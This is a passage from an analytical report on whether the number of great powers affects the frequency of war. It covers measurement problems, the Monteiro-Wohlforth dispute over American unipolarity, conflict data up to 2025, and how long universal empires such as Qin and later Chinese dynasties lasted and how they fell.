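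The alternatives have weaknesses too. Michael Beckley multiplies a country's output by its output per person, so that a large population does not make a poor country look strong. If two countries each produce 20 units, but one has 10 million people and the other 40 million, the first scores four times as high. Stimson Center analysts are wary of this measure because it makes the United States look much stronger than almost any other measure does. Output is also a poor guide to how quickly a country can rearm. In 1939 the United States had only the nineteenth-largest military in the world, and five years later it had the strongest. None of these figures accounts for distance either. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) criticizes research on pairs of states for this omission.

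### Which wars, and whose

Lists of past wars differ. *The Distribution of Wars over Time* (Mansfield, 2011) compares the main data sets, finds low correlations between them and advises caution in choosing one. Scholars of hegemonic war also disagree about which wars changed the structure of the system, and *War and Systemic Capability Reconcentration* (1988) reviews five competing definitions. In the Correlates of War data, a conflict between states must cause at least 1,000 battle deaths to count as a war, so a naval clash that kills 900 people is not counted as one.

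The samples are also mostly European. In 1816, the major powers on the project's list were Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia. China was not added until 1950, although it had the world's largest population. In Motin's view, there was no single worldwide system until about 1860, when the Second Opium War joined East Asia's system to Europe's. The early decades of the data therefore cover one region and leave out wars within China, such as the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that began in 1850 and killed millions of people. Adding Asian and ancient systems would help, as Motin does with three tripolar cases, but records of small wars from those periods are often missing.

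### Too few periods

A data set with one row per year from 1816 to 2007 has 192 rows but, by the usual classification, only three periods: multipolar until 1945, bipolar until about 1990 and unipolar after that. The years within a period are not independent tests, because the same powers, borders and alliances persist from year to year. Any difference in war between the periods could equally be due to something else that changed in 1945 or 1990.

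War is also rare. *The Behavioral Origins of War* (2004), by D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam, is among the studies that put the average chance of war between two states in a given year at about one in 14,000. Studying pairs of states gives researchers many more observations, but all the pairs in a given year have the same polarity, so the extra observations add very little information about polarity itself.

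In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) varied the number of powers and kept everything else the same, using large language models as players. In each round, players choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The best outcome for a player is attacking a passive opponent, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and then being the only one not to attack. Chupilkin ran 80 two-player games and 80 three-player games, each set split evenly among four models. War broke out in 65 percent of the two-player games and 81.3 percent of the three-player games.

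Part of that rise may come simply from having more players who could start a war. If each player attacked independently with the same probability, a war rate of 65 percent with two players would imply that each attacked about 41 percent of the time. Adding a third such player would raise the rate to 79 percent. The calculation is rough, because the models differed greatly in how readily they attacked, and about half of the two-player wars began with both attacking at once. Still, it shows how adding powers could produce more wars even if no government behaved differently.

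Other conditions had larger effects than adding a third player. When two players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. When they could send each other public messages, the rate of war fell to 42.5 percent. Chupilkin warns against generalizing from language models to states. The models also had nothing to lose, so the experiment is better evidence about the logic of the game than about governments.

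### Nuclear weapons and the Cold War

Nuclear weapons are the most serious obstacle to learning about polarity from the modern record, because the Cold War, the only period since 1816 that most scholars call bipolar, was also nuclear. The Stimson Center calls these weapons "a giant confounding variable", meaning a second cause that changed at the same time as polarity. Statistics from this period cannot show how much of the peace between the superpowers came from there being only two of them and how much came from nuclear weapons.

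A definition of bipolarity strict enough for Waltz's theory leaves only one case, the Cold War, which coincided with nuclear weapons. Wayman used a broader definition, under which about 100 of the years from 1815 to 1965 were bipolar. No more than about 20 of those years came after the invention of nuclear weapons, so his finding that wars were smaller in bipolar years does not rest on the Cold War alone. But most of the pre-nuclear years he classed as bipolar had five or more major powers, which is not what Waltz meant by a bipolar world, so a definition this broad does not test Waltz's theory.

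There may also be other reasons for the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had never fought a war against each other before 1945 either, leaving aside the small American force sent to Russia during its civil war. The Correlates of War list includes China as a major power from 1950, so by that count the Korean War was a war between major powers during the Cold War.

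Even without nuclear weapons, the Cold War's 45 years without a general war would be weak evidence that bipolarity prevents such wars. Jack Levy, who tested the polarity argument in *The Polarity of the System and International Stability* (1985), defined a general war as one that involves at least two-thirds of the great powers and kills more than 1,000 combatants per million people. Nine wars met that definition between the late fifteenth century and 1945, or about one every fifty years. If such wars begin at random at a constant rate, the chance of going 45 years without one is about 40 percent. The chance would be 100 percent if bipolarity made general war impossible, so the Cold War's record is only about two and a half times as likely under that extreme claim as under the claim that bipolarity made no difference.

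The record of past wars contains little or no evidence about a multipolar world with nuclear weapons. According to a Stimson Center analysis written in 2023, no such system had yet taken hold. If Mearsheimer's date of 2017 is right, one has existed for less than a decade, far too short a time to compare with a rate of one general war every fifty years.

### Does polarity matter at all?

The political scientist Joseph Grieco concluded in 2007 that there are "very few empirical or logical grounds" for thinking that polarity affects war or the chances of peace. The tests in the table give him considerable support. The findings on how often wars occur reverse between centuries or data sets, and Hopf found no difference when polarity changed. Theorists have also made plausible arguments for every arrangement, so theory alone cannot settle the question.

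The best reply to a finding that polarity has no effect on war is that its effects depend on other conditions. In Glenn Snyder's research on alliances, for example, most states in a multipolar system can choose among several partners, while the structure of a bipolar system decides the alignment of all but a few. Rivals may also treat a declining great power differently if they have other threats to worry about. Effects that depend on such conditions could be large and still cancel out on average. Suppose a bipolar world has two wars a decade, and a multipolar world has three if its alliances are rigid and one if they are flexible. If the multipolar years divide evenly between the two types, a researcher who ignores alliances will find an average of two wars a decade in both worlds and conclude that polarity is irrelevant.

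Several of the tests support this reply. Mansfield found that the effect of the number of powers depends on how unequal they are, and Wayman found that alliances and strength vary separately. Work based on Travlos's scale suggests that concentration helps only when the great powers also cooperate. But each added condition divides an already small number of periods into smaller groups. Wayman's preferred combination, two dominant powers with loose alliances, appears in his survey of Europe only in the early 1970s, when both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals and were already trying to reduce tensions.

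## Was the period of American dominance peaceful?

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no state could match American military power for at least two decades. Scholars have only this one unipolar period to study, and they disagree about whether it was peaceful. Some of the disagreement is over causes, but much of it comes from differences in what each side counts.

### Why a single leader might keep the peace

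In the 1990s most scholars expected American dominance to end soon. Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that it would last and that it favored peace. Of the two poles that existed in 1990, only the United States remained, and no other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against it. Wohlforth reasoned that other states therefore had no reason to build their policies around trying, which removed the contests for leadership that had driven many earlier wars between great powers.

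He thought dominance also calmed relations among the next tier of states. The United States could maintain security institutions such as NATO, and it wanted to do so to limit costly competition among the other major powers. If two of them quarreled, both could be fairly sure that the side Washington supported would win. Weaker states therefore had reason to "bandwagon", or side with the strongest power, as long as resisting it cost too much.

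From the start, Wohlforth said this argument applied less to rivalries between regional powers or to a stronger state's quarrel with a weaker one that had no close ties to Washington. He also thought the main threat to the arrangement was that the United States itself would fail to stay involved abroad.

In a 2009 article, Wohlforth added a second argument, about status. When several states are of similar strength, one may have the largest army and another the richest economy, so each can claim the higher rank and take offense if the other disputes it. A very large lead by one state removes most of that ambiguity. According to Monteiro's summary of the article, Wohlforth himself thought this argument was difficult or impossible to test conclusively, because states pursue status together with other aims in extremely complex ways. Even when the ranking is clear, a lower-ranked state may still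 resent its position.

### Weak states without a protector

Monteiro accepted that great powers cannot fight one another when there is only one. But he thought scholars of the Cold War had made a similar mistake by treating the low risk of war between the superpowers as a sign that the system was peaceful. They had overlooked wars between a superpower and a weaker state, and wars among weaker states that the superpowers supported.

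Monteiro's own theory starts with alliances. In a world with two or more great powers, a small state threatened by one can turn to another for protection, so a local dispute may grow into a confrontation between great powers. With only one great power, there is no other protector, so local disputes stay local. But a weak state on bad terms with the United States has to defend itself alone, which he calls "extreme self-help".

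Most weak states avoid this by accommodating the sole great power. Monteiro calls those that do not "recalcitrant minor powers". Often the United States has allied with a neighbor they have fought or have a grievance against, so the existing order is worth little to them. Governments in that position take risks. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although all three knew they were weaker. Recalcitrant minor powers can best protect themselves by acquiring nuclear weapons, which would make them major powers in Monteiro's classification, and the United States has strong reasons to prevent that.

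What happens next depends on the sole great power's attitude to the status quo, which Monteiro defines as territorial borders, countries' international alignments and the global distribution of power. He distinguishes three strategies.

| Strategy | What the sole great power does | Wars to expect | Monteiro's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance | Preserves all three parts of the status quo | Against weak states that arm themselves or test its limits | Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999 |
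| Offensive dominance | Tries to change at least one part in its own favor | Against weak states that refuse its demands or arm against it | Iraq in 2003 |
| Disengagement | Stays out of regions other than its own | Among other states, including major powers | None, since the United States has never tried it worldwide |

Under defensive dominance, a war can begin when a weak state tries to arm. The weak state cannot be sure that a restrained superpower will stay restrained, so it builds up its forces. The superpower objects, above all to nuclear weapons, because they make a regime almost immune to attack. Backing down would certainly leave the weak state exposed, while refusing might let it avoid defeat. Neither side can reassure the other, and the superpower may attack before the weapons are ready. Fearon described this kind of preventive war, but here the side that fears the future is by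 far the stronger one.

A war can also begin when a weak state makes a small change to the status quo and misjudges what the superpower will tolerate. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990 believing that the United States would not oppose him. American leaders were unsure at first whether to oppose him, and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, reportedly persuaded President George H. W. Bush to act. After Iraq's defeat its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore". Serbia made a similar mistake over its violence in Kosovo in 1999. It counted on Russia's support, but Russia eventually pressed it to accept NATO's terms.

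Offensive dominance puts more pressure on weak states, because the superpower makes demands that threaten a regime's survival. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States set out to install a friendlier government in Iraq and to end the weapons programs it believed Iraq had. Saddam expected France or Russia to prevent an invasion. If neither did, he thought heavy American losses would end the war. China, France and Russia opposed United Nations approval for the invasion but did little to stop the invasion itself. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told American officials that their country already had nuclear weapons.

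Monteiro argues that if the superpower disengages, each region it leaves becomes a small bipolar or multipolar system, with the usual dangers of those systems. He adds that a partial withdrawal would not keep the superpower out of war. A government that sees American forces fighting in one region has to assume that its own could be next, so it will arm anyway. To avoid such wars, the United States would have to give up all its alliances and bring all its forces home. It came closest to this in Africa, from which it largely withdrew after leaving Somalia in 1994. The war that began in Congo in 1998 and drew in several neighboring armies fits Monteiro's prediction, though he does not cite it, and Africa had many other causes of war.

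The theory also implies that one American war can make other wars more likely, because it ties down the forces that would restrain other states. Monteiro finds only one war between major powers in the period, which India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in Kashmir. It began in May 1999, while the United States was fighting over Kosovo. However, Pakistan had planned such an operation years earlier, so the timing may be a coincidence. The war ended after President Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw, which is how Wohlforth would expect a dominant power to behave.

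Michael Beckley questioned the mechanism in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), a set of reviews of Monteiro's later book. He argued that any strong state has trouble reassuring a weak enemy, whatever the number of great powers, and that both superpowers regularly clashed with weak states during the Cold War. He suggested that unipolarity might even make such clashes rarer, because a small state's defiance matters less to Washington when it can't help a rival superpower. Beckley added that no country had started a new nuclear weapons program since 1991, though Monteiro's theory implies that some should have. Syria is a likely exception, because the building that Israel bombed there in 2007 was very probably a secret reactor.

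Beckley's argument about stakes explains why the United States left most defiant states in peace, but it explains the invasion of Iraq poorly. Iraq had no great-power sponsor in 2003, and the United States still judged it worth a war.

### Counting the wars

Monteiro supported his case by comparing three periods, using the Correlates of War list of wars between states. He counted several great powers before 1946, the two superpowers from 1946 to 1989, and the United States alone from 1990 to 2011. Each great power adds one "great-power year" per calendar year, so a year with six great powers adds six.

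| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.182 |
| Calendar years | 130 | 44 | 22 |
| Wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 95 percent interval for the rate per calendar year | 0.17–0.36 | 0.01–0.20 | 0.05–0.47 |

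The first four rows come from Monteiro. By his measures, unipolarity was the most warlike arrangement, with new wars starting at more than four times the rate of the multipolar period. The last three rows, and the other calculations from his totals below, are this report's own.

Counting wars per calendar year, rather than per great-power year as Monteiro does, changes the ranking. By calendar year, wars involving a great power were most frequent under multipolarity and least frequent under bipolarity, with unipolarity in between. There were about six great powers at any time before 1946, so dividing by great-power years cuts the multipolar rate to about a sixth, but it leaves the unipolar rate unchanged because there was only one great power. Monteiro's measure is the right one for judging how warlike a typical great power was, but the calendar measure is better for judging how often great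 powers went to war overall.

Three or four wars are too few to measure a rate precisely. The last row gives exact Poisson intervals, which assume that wars break out independently at a constant rate. Each interval contains the underlying rates at which the observed number of wars would not be surprisingly high or low.

The intervals rule out Monteiro's "more than four times higher" as a literal claim about the underlying rate of war. Four times the multipolar rate would be about one war a year, but the interval for the unipolar period ends at 0.47 wars a year. The underlying rate of these wars was also probably lower under bipolarity than under multipolarity. If the two rates had been equal, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

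But the intervals do not show whether unipolarity was better or worse than either alternative. If the rate had been constant from 1946 to 2011, there would still be about a 17 percent chance of four or more of the seven wars falling in the last 22 years. The real uncertainty is larger because wars are not independent. For example, the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq both followed the September 11 attacks.

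The recount makes less difference to time spent at war. The superpowers spent a combined 14 years at war during the Cold War, so a superpower was at war in no more than 14 calendar years, or 32 percent of the period, compared with 59 percent after 1989. Monteiro adds that the first two decades of unipolarity make up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's total time at war.

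### What Wohlforth conceded and what he disputed

Wohlforth (2012) replied to Monteiro's article in a review, *Article Review 17*, and conceded two gaps in his earlier work. He accepted that American preponderance alone does not explain why the other major powers rarely fought one another, because the United States must also choose to provide security in the regions that matter most. He had also said too little about wars that involve minor powers. The first concession makes peace under a dominant power depend on what that power decides to do as well as on its strength.

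He still rejected the claim that unipolarity was not peaceful, calling it "The Most Peaceful. Ever. Period." He described Monteiro's measures as "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'" and listed others: the number of wars, the number of deaths, the chance that any given state is at war, military spending relative to the economy and, perhaps best, the chance that any individual will die in organized violence. By all of these, he said, the world was living through its most peaceful period since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century.

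The year-by-year count partly supports this jibe. Of Monteiro's 13 years at war, 11 are the years from 2001 to 2011, and the war in Afghanistan covers all of them. Wohlforth pointed out that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq soon changed character, as new, internationally recognized governments accepted American help against insurgents. Those two insurgencies account for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars between 1990 and the time he wrote, but Monteiro's theory is about relations between states. If only the years in which the United States attacked another government count (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003), the share of years at war falls from 59 percent to 18 percent, the same as for a great power in the multipolar period. This count leaves out most of the fighting, a serious omission if the question is how much violence American dominance led to.

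Wohlforth's other main objection was that Monteiro had not compared unipolarity with the alternatives closely enough. Great-power protection often fails in any system, as Monteiro himself notes, so a weak state may be little worse off without the prospect of it. Protectors can also make wars worse. Many scholars think the superpowers' rivalry made regional wars during the Cold War far deadlier.

Monteiro and Wohlforth disagreed less about the facts than their titles suggest. Monteiro (2014), in *The Sources of Conflict under Unipolarity*, granted that the overall level of international conflict had been fairly low since the Cold War, but said American military activity had been particularly high. Wohlforth agreed that the period had not felt peaceful to anyone in or near the American military. They disagreed about the future: Monteiro expected the wars to continue for as long as American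 preponderance did, while Wohlforth thought unipolarity allowed the interventions but did not require them. He hoped the United States would learn from Iraq as it had from Korea and Vietnam, after which it relied more on proxy wars and covert operations.

### American interventions after 1990

Four wars are a small sample, but the United States has used or threatened force far more often than it has gone to war. The Military Intervention Project, the database that Hägerdal and colleagues used to compare the Cold War with the years after it, also includes those cases.

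Interventions tend to lead to further interventions, as when the 1991 war with Iraq led to more than a decade of air patrols over that country. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore mistake this tendency for an effect of unipolarity. To account for it, Hägerdal and colleagues used ARIMAX models, a kind of regression for data in time order. These models predict each period's figure from the preceding figures and the model's own recent errors, and can be used to test whether outside influences, such as a change in polarity, improve the prediction. Hägerdal and colleagues still found that interventions were significantly more frequent after 1990.

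The finding supports Monteiro's view that a sole great power uses its freedom to intervene more. But another lasting change around 1990 may have caused the increase, such as precision-guided weapons that let the United States attack with fewer losses. More threats, shows of force and small strikes also do not necessarily mean more deaths.

### The record since 2011

Monteiro's figures stop in 2011 and Wohlforth wrote his review in 2012. Violence has increased since then, which counts against the optimistic view. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) uses data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, which counts a conflict once it causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Conflicts Between States Highest Level Since World War II*, PRIO found in its 2026 report that every year since 2013 had been more violent than nearly every earlier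 year since the Cold War.

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of the data for 2025, reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Thirteen were wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year, the most wars since 1992. Eight conflicts were between states, also a record, up from four in 2024 (Rustad, 2026, *Conflict trends*) and two in 2023.

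The eight conflicts differ greatly in scale. Russia's war against Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 percent of all battle deaths worldwide. PRIO also lists conflicts between India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, Israel and Syria, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia, as well as confrontations linked to a regional conflict that involved Yemen and the United States.

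Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) reported that organized violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024. PRIO ranks 2025 as the third-deadliest year since 1989. Much of the rise came from violence against civilians, which killed 76,500 people, up from 14,200 in 2024, mainly because of massacres in Sudan. These deaths provide little direct evidence about relations between great powers.

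Some of the records partly reflect how the figures are counted. The United Nations has more than three times as many members as it had in 1946, so many more states could have a conflict. By Wohlforth's preferred measure, 244,600 deaths in a population of about 8.2 billion come to about 3 per 100,000 people, a small risk for the average person. But the number of states and the population changed little between 2023 and 2025, so they can't explain the fourfold rise in conflicts between states.

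Therese Pettersson, who leads the Uppsala project, links the increase partly to a shift toward a more multipolar world, in which the United States acts less clearly as the world's policeman than it once did. According to Lebanon24's Arabic report on the 2025 data, she also mentioned less effective diplomacy and said that no single American administration explains a rise that began long ago. Her view fits both Wohlforth's warning about American withdrawal and Monteiro's account of disengagement, since neither expected other states to stay at peace if the United States stopped restraining them. However, the United States took part in some of the fighting in 2025, so the year is not a clear example of disengagement.

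### Is the world still unipolar?

Whether these conflicts count for or against unipolarity depends on whether it still exists. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argued in a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs* that it does, because no other state comes close to equalling the United States. A critic in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange in the same magazine, answered that a country with enough "good enough" technology can influence major decisions without having the best. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and now makes many of the chips the world economy runs on. The critic doubted that the American technological lead would decide a war between the two countries.

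Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, argues that the world changed from unipolar to bipolar in the late 2010s, with the United States and China as the two poles. He relies on a method that political scientist Jennifer Lind published in 2024. Scholars agree much more about which states were great powers in the past than about which are today, so Lind measured how past great powers compared with the strongest state of their time and used that range to identify today's great powers. Many past great powers had competed fiercely with the strongest state without being its equal.

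| Share of the American level | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Total output, adjusted for prices | 133% | About 20% |
| Output, also adjusted for output per person | 42% | 9% |
| Military spending | About 33% | 8.8% |

China is well above the historical range for economic strength and clearly within it for military spending. Russia has about as many soldiers as the United States but falls short on the other indicators. Toft adds that Russia has struggled to defeat Ukraine, whose prewar economy and military spending were only about a tenth of Russia's. Aid from Western governments, worth about two and a half times Ukraine's prewar annual output, weakens this evidence. Lind's method also leaves out technology and political competence, for which there are no comparable historical figures.

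Others count more poles. Mearsheimer and Motin include Russia because they put more weight on military forces. Stimson Center analysts use the term "unbalanced multipolarity" for a world with several poles of unequal strength.

| Who | Poles today | The system to which the conflicts of 2025 would belong |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks and Wohlforth | The United States | Unipolar |
| Toft | The United States and China | Bipolar, or in transition to it |
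| Mearsheimer and Motin | The United States, China and Russia | Multipolar, with three poles |
| Stimson Center analysts | Several, of unequal strength | Multipolar |

This is a problem for Wohlforth, who argued that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. If unipolarity has lasted until now, it includes the war in Ukraine and the highest number of conflicts between states since 1946. If it ended around 2017, most of that violence came later, but unipolarity lasted less than three decades and still included the first years of the rise in violence that began in 2013.

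The rate of American wars also depends on the dates chosen for unipolarity. If unipolarity lasted until 2017 and the United States fought no further war that qualified, the four wars took place over 28 years instead of 22. The rate then falls to 0.14 a year, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.37, which still overlaps with the intervals for the other two systems.

Toft instead attributes the danger to the change between systems. When the great powers change, weaker states can no longer be sure who will support them, and some attack while a rival is weak or arm in fear of being next. Wars among lesser states followed the shifts of 1918, 1945 and 1989. On this view, the wars in Kuwait and the former Yugoslavia were part of the change to unipolarity. In Toft's account, the years from about 2000 to 2019 were quieter because unipolarity was established, and American-led operations made up most of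 the fighting between states. Several wars since 2020, including those between Azerbaijan and Armenia and between Russia and Ukraine, would belong to the change now under way.

His explanation has the advantage of covering both the early 1990s and the early 2020s, though he says it is too soon for firm conclusions. He also expects such wars mainly in regions that matter less to the two strongest powers, because those powers will watch each other closely and make firm commitments in the Indo-Pacific. The fighting between Thailand and Cambodia in 2025 does not fit that expectation well, since Thailand is an American treaty ally and Cambodia hosts Chinese warships at its Ream naval base.

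## How long did empires without rivals last, and how did they fail?

Universal empires are a closer historical match for a singleton than any unipole. Roman and Chinese emperors taxed and appointed governors across most of the world they knew well, whereas the United States could not tax France or appoint the governors of Japan's prefectures, even when no state could match it. Every universal empire, however, eventually met a threat it could not stop.

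### How often balancing failed

Balance-of-power theory implies that universal empires should hardly ever form. Waltz wrote in 1993 that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". But theorists had drawn almost all their evidence from modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collected eight case studies from other times and places.

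Conquerors overcame their rivals in several of these systems. Assyria dominated the Middle East by the seventh century BC, Rome took over the Mediterranean, the Maurya dynasty united most of India, and Qin conquered China. Balancing worked in Greece, where an alliance of cities drove back a Persian invasion in 480 and 479 BC. In East Asia between 1300 and 1900, China's neighbors mostly accepted its higher rank and did not ally against it.

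Kaufman and colleagues concluded that this evidence contradicts much of the conventional wisdom about balancing. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) is a joint article on the question by all nine contributors. Eight cases are too few to estimate reliably how often balancing fails, and a successful conquest leaves more records than one that neighbors stopped early. But Waltz made a claim about all systems of states, so a few clear failures of balancing are enough to refute it.

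A weaker version of balance-of-power theory may survive. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a scholar's post on the blog Duck of Minerva, separates the pressures Waltz described from the outcome he predicted. States under anarchy may try to balance against a stronger power and still lose.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

Between 475 and 221 BC, China was a system of competing kingdoms with armies, embassies and shifting alliances. Qin's rivals tried to contain it by joining forces. Five kingdoms attacked Qin together in 318 BC, and other coalitions formed over the next eighty years. In 257 BC two of Qin's neighbors saved a third by breaking Qin's siege of its capital.

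Victoria Tin-bor Hui, who wrote the volume's chapter on ancient China, argues that conquerors are normally stopped because other states combine against them and because each new conquest takes more resources to win and hold. In her account, Qin overcame the second obstacle through reform. From 356 BC its minister Shang Yang registered households, tied land to taxes and military service, and gave soldiers higher rank for killing enemies. Qin could then send much of its population to war without depending on nobles or hired troops.

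Qin overcame coalitions by dividing them. In 313 BC, according to the traditional account, its envoy promised the king of Chu a large territory if he broke with his ally Qi. After the king did so, the envoy offered him a hundredth of the land. Chu attacked Qin in anger and lost. The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled* (2008) also lists bribery and the mass killing of defeated soldiers among Qin's methods. After the battle of Changping in 260 BC, Qin reportedly killed 400,000 men from Zhao who had surrendered. Modern historians doubt the number, but Zhao never recovered its former strength.

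Qin's final wars against its rivals took nine years. It conquered Han in 230 BC, took Zhao's capital in 228, and then defeated Wei, Chu, Yan and finally Qi in 221. Qi had given the others little help and surrendered almost without a fight. Its behavior resembles the buck-passing of the 1930s, except that there was no power outside the system to reverse the result.

Hui contrasts Qin with European rulers, who often weakened their own states by borrowing to pay for wars, hiring mercenaries and selling offices. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao has objected that earlier Chinese kingdoms also relied on self-defeating measures, which makes the contrast less sharp. *Serving All under Heaven* argues instead that intellectuals prepared the way for unification by denying regional states any legitimacy. That could explain why educated people accepted a single empire, but not why Qin was the state that created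 one.

Qin's empire lasted only fifteen years. When the First Emperor died in 210 BC, two officials suppressed his choice of heir and installed a younger son. Conscripts rebelled the next year, the conquered kingdoms reappeared, and the dynasty fell in 206 BC. Four years of civil war followed before the Han dynasty reunited the country.

### Did empires grow more fragile with age?

Researchers disagree about whether empires became more likely to collapse as they aged. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600, using data compiled by Rein Taagepera. The empires lasted about 220 years on average. It found that their risk of collapse did not depend on their age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk rose steeply over about the first two centuries and then leveled off.

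Two imaginary groups of 1,000 empires illustrate the difference. In the first, 40 percent of the surviving empires end each century, close to the 37 percent that Arbesman's average implies. In the second, the share that ends each century rises from 20 to 60 percent and then stays there.

| Century of life | Constant risk | Survivors at its end | Rising risk | Survivors at its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
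| First | 40% | 600 | 20% | 800 |
| Second | 40% | 360 | 40% | 480 |
| Third | 40% | 216 | 60% | 192 |
| Fourth | 40% | 130 | 60% | 77 |

If the risk of collapse is constant, an empire that has lasted 200 years has the same 60 percent chance of surviving another century as a new one. If the risk rises with age, its chance has fallen from 80 percent when it was new to 40 percent. Nearly the same number of empires reach age 300 in both cases, although their risks along the way are very different.

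The pattern of rising risk rests on more data. The study covered 324 states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, and a second database of 291 polities gave a similar result, according to Resilience, an environmental news site. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and rulers who extract too much wealth may slowly weaken a state. *The vulnerability of aging states* treats conquests, coups, earthquakes and droughts as immediate causes of failure that a younger state might have survived.

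Missing records could produce the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 empires each faced a 40 percent risk of ending in any given century, but half of those that ended in their first century left no trace. Historians would then list 800 empires, of which 200, or 25 percent, ended in their first century. The figure for every later century would still be 40 percent, so the risk would seem to rise with age even though it was constant.

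The rules for inclusion may have a similar effect. To qualify for the main database that Scheffer's team used, a state needed institutions that could work without relying on the ruler's charisma (Kemp, 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*). A state that fell apart when its founder died may therefore be missing, which would make young states look safer than they were. The second database is not a fully independent check, because Kemp drew some of his entries from it.

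The newest large count, Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025), supports Arbesman. Its 168 empires lasted an average of 298 years, with a median of 210, which is close to what a constant risk of collapse would produce. A statistical test found no conflict between the data and a constant risk, but the test was lenient because it used an average taken from the same data. If the risk is constant, an empire has about a 3.5 percent chance of lasting a thousand years using Ciliberti's average, or about 1 percent using Arbesman's.

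These figures depend on what counts as the end of an empire. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one state but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Kemp records an end when a state collapses, has a coup, or changes its dynasty or political form, as Rome did when it moved from republic to empire. CSER, the Cambridge research center behind the database, also keeps a version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Kemp left out thirty cases because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain, including Elam and Venice, two of Ciliberti's longest-lived empires.

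A more serious problem is that most of these states had rivals. Ciliberti's list includes Venice and the Third Reich, neither of which ruled an entire system of states. An empire without rivals might last longer because no state its size can attack it, or it might decay faster because it has less reason to reform. The studies did not separate empires with rivals from those without, so their averages do not show which is true.

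The dynasties that ruled a unified China are a small sample of empires without equals. The dates below are approximate and cover only the years when each dynasty ruled most of the country.

| Dynasty | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Qin | 15 | Stolen succession, revolt by conscripts, civil war |
| Former Han and Xin | 224 | Usurpation, war with nomads, floods, civil war |
| Later Han | 195 | Peasant revolt, war among generals, partition |
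| Western Jin | 36 | War among princes, then nomad conquest of the north |
| Sui | 29 | Failed wars in Korea, revolts |
| Tang | 289 | Army mutiny, provinces slipping from control, overthrow by a general |
| Yuan | 89 | Succession disputes, floods, epidemics, revolts |
| Ming | 276 | Famine, revolt, then Manchu invasion |
| Qing | 268 | Foreign defeats, revolts, revolution |

Four of the nine dynasties fell within a century. The other five lasted 195 to 289 years, which fits the upper limit of about 300 years that Washington State University reports for Chinese dynasties. With only nine cases, this grouping could easily be a coincidence.

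### How they ended

Almost all of these dynasties fell for more than one reason. The Xin dynasty, which lasted from AD 9 to 23, fought a costly campaign against the nomads. The Yellow River then flooded on a huge scale, and the campaign and the flooding together set off a civil war. A government that had spent less on war might have been able to feed the flood's victims.

Succession was a frequent danger to empires. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* found that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BC and AD 1911 ended at a constant rate, and half ended within ten years. That implies about seven successions a century. If one succession in twenty led to a war that destroyed the dynasty, about 30 percent of dynasties would fall each century, whatever their age. By contrast, *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) found that Roman emperors' risk of violent death was not constant. Rome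 had no settled rule of succession, and in the half-century after AD 235 it had more than twenty emperors, most of whom died violently.

Provincial revolts were most dangerous when soldiers led them. An empire needed large armies far from its capital, and their commanders could turn them against the court. An Lushan, a general who held three frontier commands, did this to the Tang in 755. The dynasty survived only by giving other generals so much power that many of them stopped sending taxes.

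Disease and climate usually contributed to the fall of empires by causing or worsening other problems. Drought on the steppe killed the nomads' herds, which drove the nomads to raid Chinese farms. An epidemic that reached Rome in AD 165 killed soldiers and taxpayers while tribes were pressing on the Danube. Neither disaster ended an empire directly, but each left less money and fewer soldiers for the next crisis.

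*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) describes the territory of empires as growing, peaking and shrinking along a single type of curve. Ciliberti found such shrinkage only in empires that lasted longer than three centuries. Shorter-lived empires typically grew to their greatest size and stayed there until the end, so changes in their territory would have given little warning. He measured size by counting the modern countries an empire covered, which is too crude to show the loss of a few provinces.

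### Counting the dead when the Han fell

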